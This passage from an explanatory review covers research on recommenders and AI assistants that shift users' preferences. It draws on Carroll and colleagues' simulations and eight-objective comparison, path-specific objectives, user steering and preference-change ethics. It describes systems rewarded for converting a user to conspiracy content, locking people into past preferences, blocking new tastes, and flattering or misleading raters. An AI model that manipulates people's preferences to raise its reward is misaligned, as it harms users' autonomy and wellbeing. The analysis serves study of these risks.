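Oddly, the items people picked with the penalised long-horizon recommender suited their initial preferences (6.21) better than the preferences they held at the time (5.28), which makes the "distance" from the initial preferences negative. The recommender seems to have been partly serving people's initial preferences instead of their current ones.

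### When the designer has to estimate

A real designer would not know how users' preferences evolve. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained two more long-horizon recommenders inside the learned model, one with the penalty and one without, and used the same model to evaluate them. It estimated summed scores of 15.15 with the penalty and 7.17 without it, while the true scores were 15.52 and 3.36. The model ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at more than twice its true value. Most of that error came from the score under the natural baseline, which the model estimated at 1.48 when it was actually −1.83. The model had dangerously underestimated how far the recommender would pull people from their natural course.

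Ranking two recommenders this far apart is also an easy test. When the gap was small, the model wrongly ranked the penalised recommender trained in simulation above the one trained on the true users, which had the higher true score. On these results, the method might help a designer reject a bad recommender, but a fixed pass mark would be risky.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the method on real users' data. The closest check is *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tested predictions of clicks. It ran two ranking policies from a large shopping platform on simulated users, and compared the difference in click rates with the one the platform had measured in a randomised test. The paper's own simulator did best, reproducing 71 per cent of the real difference. The others ranged from 0.4 to 215 per cent. All of them got the direction right, so here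 too the simulators were better at ranking policies than at judging the size of an effect. Predicting a shift in preferences should be harder, because the designer never observes the actual shift.

Language models can also simulate users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users who saw only action and horror films came to rate those genres more highly, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. Repeated exposure is known to have a similar effect on people, but this result doesn't establish that the size or speed of the change is realistic, and the paper calls for further validation.

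A forecast can also fail because the recommender keeps learning. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to bed. In a randomised experiment, the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75 per cent, and use stayed higher for weeks after it ended. Their explanation is that the algorithm learned from users' reactions that some of them already liked celebrity content, and then showed them more of it. A designer who simulated only the users' response to the clips, and not the algorithm's later updates, would have missed the lasting effect.

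### The assumptions behind the baseline

The sleep campaign also illustrates a problem with treating random recommendations as natural. Showing people content they would not otherwise have seen influences them, however it is selected. A random feed also depends on what the catalogue contains. If most new uploads were about gambling, a random recommender would mostly show gambling, and any resulting interest in it would count as natural. Real people might also stop using a random feed, whereas the simulated users had to pick something from every slate.

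Data for this baseline are scarce too. KuaiRand, a public dataset from a Chinese video app, contains random recommendations, but *When Category Means Move* (2026) notes that the app inserted them into ordinary feeds rather than showing a separate group of users only random items. The dataset therefore shows how people react to an occasional random video, but not how their tastes would develop if they saw only random videos. Carroll and colleagues' simulated data were more useful for this purpose because half came from a recommender that, 80 per cent of the time, chose randomly in exactly the way the baseline required.

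The choice rule is a further assumption. When Carroll and colleagues gave the model a moderately wrong β, it still inferred preferences nearly as well as a method given the true dynamics, but larger errors made the results worse. They argue that some such assumption is almost unavoidable, because learning the choice rule and the way preferences change at the same time seems too difficult. A standard algorithm for learning both assumes that the changes are linear and that the designer knows how many dimensions the user's internal state has, and they expect neither to hold for real users. Their rule allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones, so if someone consistently watches videos they later wish they had skipped, a model using the rule would infer that they prefer those videos.

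### Removing the incentive instead

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) aims to remove the incentive to change people rather than penalise the change. A recommender's action can raise future engagement directly or by changing the user's preferences, and the proposed objective counts only the direct effect. The designer estimates how preferences would develop under some default, such as random recommendations, and scores the system's actions as if preferences had developed that way. If the recommender converted the sports fan, later political videos would still score 0, because by default the fan would have stayed at (1, 0).

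In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The agent can take the long way round for 1 point, or push the person into the river and take the short path for 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person. The modified agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it goes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender could adapt to a new taste without having a reason to create it.

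Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' toy news service. Preferences drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, so it changes their preferences even without an incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, which is hard to prove. Carroll and colleagues' penalty has an advantage here because it applies to any measured shift, whatever the cause.

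Both methods depend on a model of the user. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't separate direct effects from effects that work through preferences, so the designer has to use simulation or make further assumptions. Carroll and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that an objective based on natural preferences can still reward a system for influencing the user. *Constructive Alignment* also proposes limiting how far preferences diverge from those under a reference policy, but the proposal is conceptual and untested.

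### Letting users steer

Users might instead train the algorithm themselves by ignoring what they don't want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this would be worthwhile. In the model, a deliberate part of the user decides whether to open an item, and an impulsive part decides how long to stay. One of two items is tempting and holds the user longer, while the other is worth more to her. The algorithm maximises time spent, so it favours the tempting item unless she refuses it often enough.

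Each refusal costs her whatever value the tempting item has. If other users' behaviour already tilts the algorithm strongly towards that item, refusing pays only when she looks far enough ahead. The number of interactions she takes into account must exceed

r_b / (r_b − r_a)

where r_b is the value of the better item and r_a that of the tempting one. If these are 10 and 5, the threshold is two interactions. If they are 10 and 9, it is ten, so steering demands the most foresight when each wrong recommendation costs her least. A user who falls short of the threshold goes along with the algorithm.

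A button for signalling disinterest would help the user, even if pressing it were slightly annoying. Suppose the two items have values of 10 and 9, the tempting item holds her twice as long, and pressing the button subtracts half a point. By Shirali's formula, the button lowers the threshold from ten interactions to six, because she can reveal what she wants without always giving up the tempting item.

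The result is purely theoretical, but studies of real people support parts of the idea. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports that people adapt their behaviour to shape future content, based on a music recommendation experiment that varied what listeners knew about how the system learned. *CLEAR* (2026) describes randomised tests on Instagram, where users can tell the system about their interests. When a user had suppressed an interest, adding a demotion of similar content to the existing filter made that interest reappear 12 per cent less often on the same day and 24 per cent less often at 28 days than with the filter alone. More controls don't necessarily make steering easier, though. In two studies of a feed-building tool for the social network Bluesky, *PILOT* (2025) found that people's experience depended on whether they could understand what the system had recorded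 about them and check its effects.

These controls correct a system's errors about what its users want. Shirali assumes that users' interests stay fixed during a session and that users know what they value. If a recommender had already changed what users wanted, they would steer it towards their new preferences. Once converted, Bob could use the same button to remove everything except conspiracy content.

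## Which preferences should count when the system can change them?

Designers who penalize preference shifts must choose which preferences to measure the shift from, and those who rely on user feedback are relying on the preferences users have when they give it. Either way, the designer has chosen to serve one version of the user, who may be the person who signed up, the person they would have been without the recommender, or the person they are now. Bob's original self and his converted self each want a system that the other would hate, and measuring their preferences more accurately won't settle which of them should get the system they want.

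### Preferences about preferences

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that leads someone to like or dislike something. Habits, emotional reactions, intentions and goals all qualify. By this definition, an app that gets someone into the habit of checking it every few minutes has changed a preference, even if the person would still rank ways of spending an evening as before. Almost any influence on a person's mood also counts as a preference change, so a designer can't use the definition alone to decide which changes to worry about.

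One causal framework has three factors that shape preferences. The first is behaviour, since people often come to like what they already do. The second is capability, or physical and mental skill, since people tend to prefer what they find easy. The third is choice architecture, the environment in which people choose, including what is on the screen and what other people are doing. Behaviour also affects the other two factors and responds to them. For example, if an app puts a language lesson at the top of its home screen, more people will take the lesson, get better at it and perhaps start to enjoy it. The same could happen with a betting game.

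This loop weakens the common defence that behavioural design influences what people do without forcing them or removing options. A designer who meant to change only behaviour may change preferences too. The framework maps what affects what, but it doesn't measure how large the effects are.

Franklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preference that a recommender's data rarely contain. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, as when someone with racist instincts wishes not to have them. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences are formed. A person might be happy to learn to love opera by going with a friend, but object to acquiring that love through subliminal messages.

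Preference-change preferences, which are people's preferences about how their own preferences change, help to separate permissible change from manipulation. Franklin and colleagues collect several existing standards for drawing this distinction. A 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act prohibited subliminal techniques that distort behaviour and cause harm. One philosophical argument holds that hidden influence undermines autonomy because people can't understand why they have the resulting preference. That would rule out induced addiction but allow learning and deliberate work on one's own character. Another standard counts influence as manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. These standards can conflict, since automatic enrolment in a pension may serve people's own goals while hardly engaging their reflection. Franklin and colleagues give no rule for such cases.

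A designer who serves someone's idealised preferences, the ones they would have with full information, no pressure and plenty of time to think, has already taken a view on which preferences that person endorses. Franklin and colleagues argue that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of their lives, and they might not accept a calm, fully informed version of themselves as the judge. Even when a person does hold a meta-preference, a weak one shouldn't override a strong ordinary preference.

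Franklin and colleagues call for a new field, "Preference Science", that would draw on psychology, economics, computer science, philosophy and law. Its experiments would treat preference as the main outcome and vary capability, behaviour and the choice environment. Such experiments are needed because most of those on feeds and chatbots measured opinions or stated values instead. Companies are best placed to run them because they hold the data and can change their interfaces quickly, so Franklin and colleagues want commercial experiments on behaviour to follow ethical and legal protocols.

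### A model in which the reward function can change

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues give the problem a mathematical form. The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, makes three changes:

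- It adds a set Θ of mental states that the person could be in. Each state, θ, includes whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- It has a separate reward function, R_θ, for each of these states.
- Its transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability of the next situation s′ and the next mental state θ′, given the current ones and the system's action a.

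An action can therefore change both the world and the function that scores it. Each version of the person can also score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different state. For example, the model can record what original Bob thinks should happen to him if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. A designer could instead use a standard model and list the person's preferences as part of the situation. The obvious way to score that model is to judge each moment by the preferences held at that moment, but this already assumes an answer to the question of which preferences should count.

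A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because his original reward function favours never showing him conspiracy content and his converted one favours always showing it.

Most people would probably side with original Bob. To test whether a formula could capture that judgment, Carroll and colleagues introduce Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana gives being nudged and being left alone the same scores that original Bob gives exposure and inaction. Energised Diana's scores match converted Bob's, and the transitions are also the same. Nudging Diana seems much easier to defend than converting Bob, but a rule that uses only the mathematical structure has to treat the two cases alike.

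Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on the model leaving out what makes exercise better than conspiracy theories, but they doubt that designers could get people to express everything relevant as scores. The argument seems strong against a universal formula but weaker against choosing an objective for one product. A fitness app could favour energised Diana, but a social media feed influences hobbies, politics and travel plans at once, so its designer has no such easy choice.

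### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. In the table, R(t; θ) is the score the person in state θ would give step t. The person starts in state θ₀, is in state θₜ at step t, and ends in state θ_H. All totals are expected values.

| Objective | What the system maximises or requires | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σₜ R(t; θₜ) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards changing people into versions that give higher scores |
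| Final | Σₜ R(t; θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores everyone but the last self, whom the system may have shaped |
| Initial | Σₜ R(t; θ₀) | A system that ignores later preferences should have no reason to change them | Can hold people to old preferences, or change them anyway |
| Natural-shift | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × R(t; θ) | Preferences should be free to develop as they would have without the system | Gives up on improving on that development, and can still disturb it |
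| Constrained real-time | Σₜ R(t; θₜ), using only policies that leave the development of preferences as it would be under inaction | With influence ruled out, serving the current self is safe | Often permits little besides inaction |
| Myopic | R(t; θₜ) for the current step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to shape it | Can still favour clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged | Σₜ R(t; θ_p) for one chosen state θ_p | One version of the person is right | Somebody must choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
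| ParetoUD | A policy that every θ scores at least as high as inaction, and that can't be improved for one θ without getting worse for another | No version of the person should lose out because the system exists | Often permits only inaction |

Several of these objectives resemble current practice. A recommender trained on accumulated clicks roughly follows the real-time objective. Training a chatbot on human ratings resembles the final objective, because people rate an answer after it may already have flattered or misled them. It can also resemble the myopic objective if each answer counts as a single step. Carroll and colleagues draw these parallels under strong simplifying assumptions, for example that the system can infer a rater's mental state from its data.

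For Bob, the real-time objective favours conversion when there are three or more steps. The final objective favours it even with one step, because converted Bob would score the earlier exposure at +100, while unconverted Bob would score inaction at only +10. The other objectives leave Bob unconverted, provided that the designer picks the original Bob when an objective requires privileging one version of him.

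Real-time reward can also fail when a person's earlier and later selves agree. Carroll and colleagues describe a person who initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, the person scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer inaction by five points. Over three steps, constant inaction totals 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Maximizing real-time reward therefore favors influence, which both versions reject, because the influenced version scores everything higher. A defender could reply that it is good for people to be in a state where everything feels better, but this assumes that the two sets of scores are on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a judgment on which all the person's selves agree.

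### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

The initial objective can keep Bob fixed in the preferences he had when the system recorded them, although it looks cautious because it seems to leave him alone and ignores what he might become. If he was already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the system would keep showing him conspiracy content and would convert him again if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the record may not help, because a person whom the system has kept in one state may sincerely ask to stay there.

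The same objective can also give a system a reason to prevent new tastes from forming. In a cooking game, Carroll and colleagues imagine a player who cares about the score and about delivering soup but has no interest in handling onions. Players come to enjoy whatever they do, so a robot partner serving the player's initial preferences has a reason to block the player's access to onions, even when using one would raise the score. Lock-in could also affect whole populations. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) used a mathematical model and simulations, and found that assistants which pull users strongly towards their past values slow the users' adaptation when social norms change.

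Serving a person's initial preferences doesn't guarantee that those preferences will last. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will dislike that life.

By Derek's initial preferences, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him forever. This changes his preferences, and he then scores every further step of his new life at −10. The change is a side effect of giving him the life he initially wanted, and the objective gives no weight to his later unhappiness.

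The best policy is the same under the natural-shift objective, because Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet without the assistant. The baseline that protected simulated users from a recommender therefore does not protect him. The best policy under the final objective is stranger. The assistant keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then stops, so that he is ambitious again when he looks back.

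Real-time reward counts Derek's unhappiness as it happens, so it leaves him alone, but it converts Bob. Unless we choose which version of each man to privilege case by case, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone, and both also leave Diana on the couch. That may be the right outcome for Diana, who has asked for peace, but neither objective takes into account whether exercise would be good for her.

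### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow some influence, since tutors and therapists are useful partly because they change people. UD stands for unambiguous desirability: every reachable version of the person expects at least as much total reward from the policy as from inaction. Among the policies that pass this test, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for the rest.

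The rule works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Stuck Taylor, cook Taylor and teacher Taylor all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career, though ParetoUD gives no basis for choosing between them. It also doesn't require comparing the size of one self's gain with another's loss, so it avoids the problem of scale that undermines real-time reward.

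In most cases, the selves disagree. Each exposure to conspiracy content leaves original Bob 110 points worse off than inaction would, so he vetoes all of it, and tired Diana vetoes every nudge. One objecting self is enough to block an action, but inaction always passes because it can't be worse than itself. A system that could change someone more has more selves to satisfy.

Some of the selves whose preferences ParetoUD counts may never exist. Suppose the system could show Bob a good newspaper, which he would enjoy and converted Bob would hate. ParetoUD forbids this, even though Bob would never become a conspiracy theorist under this policy. Converted Bob's preferences count merely because the system could manipulate Bob into having them. The designer could fix this by excluding selves that only manipulation could produce, but would then have to decide what counts as manipulation, which ParetoUD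 was meant to avoid.

*Constructive Alignment* criticises ParetoUD on similar grounds, arguing that robustness to every reward function becomes trivial without some standard for judging preference change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that ParetoUD is conservative. They suggest that if it permits only inaction, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

### Weighing selves and judging changes

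Instead of giving each self a veto, one could give each a weight. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) Carroll and colleagues discuss, proposes that a person facing such a choice should maximise a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Bob's numbers show how much then depends on the weights. Compared with inaction, each exposure costs original Bob 110 points and gains converted Bob 200. If converted Bob has weight w and original Bob has the rest, constant exposure beats constant inaction when

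200w > 110(1 − w)

which means when w is above about 0.35. The calculation also needs the two men's scores to be comparable.

Carroll and colleagues regard the proposal as significant progress but see no clear way to choose the weights for a series of decisions. If a person resets the weights for each decision, even reasonable weights could produce inconsistent plans. They also question whether weights and utilities can be separated, since original Bob's low score for conspiracy content may already reflect how little he wants his converted self to count. Another difficulty is that Pettigrew was writing about people making their own choices, whereas an AI system can create a person's future selves and then weigh their interests.

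Nora Ammann, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, asks instead which changes in values are legitimate. This connects with people's preferences about how their preferences change, because both concern how someone came to want something. A fair debate and a stream of fabricated videos might both turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and if he gave both the same scores, a model containing only those scores would treat them the same. But asking about legitimacy leaves open which processes are legitimate, and what to do when a legitimate process leads someone to preferences their earlier self would have hated.

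The 2024 model can't directly represent such concerns. Its reward functions score situations and actions, but not a move from one reward function to another. A smoker can give cigarettes a high score but can't separately score no longer wanting them. A meta-preference appears only indirectly, when the policy that a reward function favours happens to change the person. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score the changes themselves. That would record what the smoker wants more faithfully, but it wouldn't resolve Bob's case, since converted Bob may well want to remain converted.

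Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, propose to govern how preferences develop. The system would maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five conditions. Besides limiting how far and how fast it shifts preferences, it should avoid creating conflict between people's immediate wants and their deeper values, and avoid making them more wrong about the facts on which their preferences depend. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open. The remaining condition, reflective endorsement, requires that

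D(τ; θ_T) < ε

where τ is the whole course of the interaction, θ_T is the person's state at the end, D is how dissatisfied that person is on looking back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will accept.

Reflective endorsement would protect Derek if he ended up regretting his life as a poet, but it wouldn't protect Bob, who is content when he looks back after his conversion. Like the final objective, it lets the system shape the preferences used to judge it. The condition about facts could still rule out Bob's conversion if the conspiracy theories are false. But it explicitly excludes moral disagreement, so it wouldn't stop a system from moving someone towards harsher moral views without misleading them. In that case, only the limit on the size and speed of the shift would offer much protection, and Kanwal and Tran don't say where to set it.

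Kanwal and Tran call these conditions meta-preferences, a term they take from Franklin and colleagues but use differently. Franklin's group means a preference held by the person whose preferences are at stake, whereas Kanwal and Tran mean a constraint on the system, which a user might reject. For example, someone might want an assistant to change them quickly so that they can quit gambling. Kanwal and Tran recognise part of this problem when they say that comparing people with how they would develop without intervention is a poor guide if their existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They suggest that a fair comparison for an educational system might be a human tutor. They leave the choice of comparison, and the size of each limit, to whoever builds the system.
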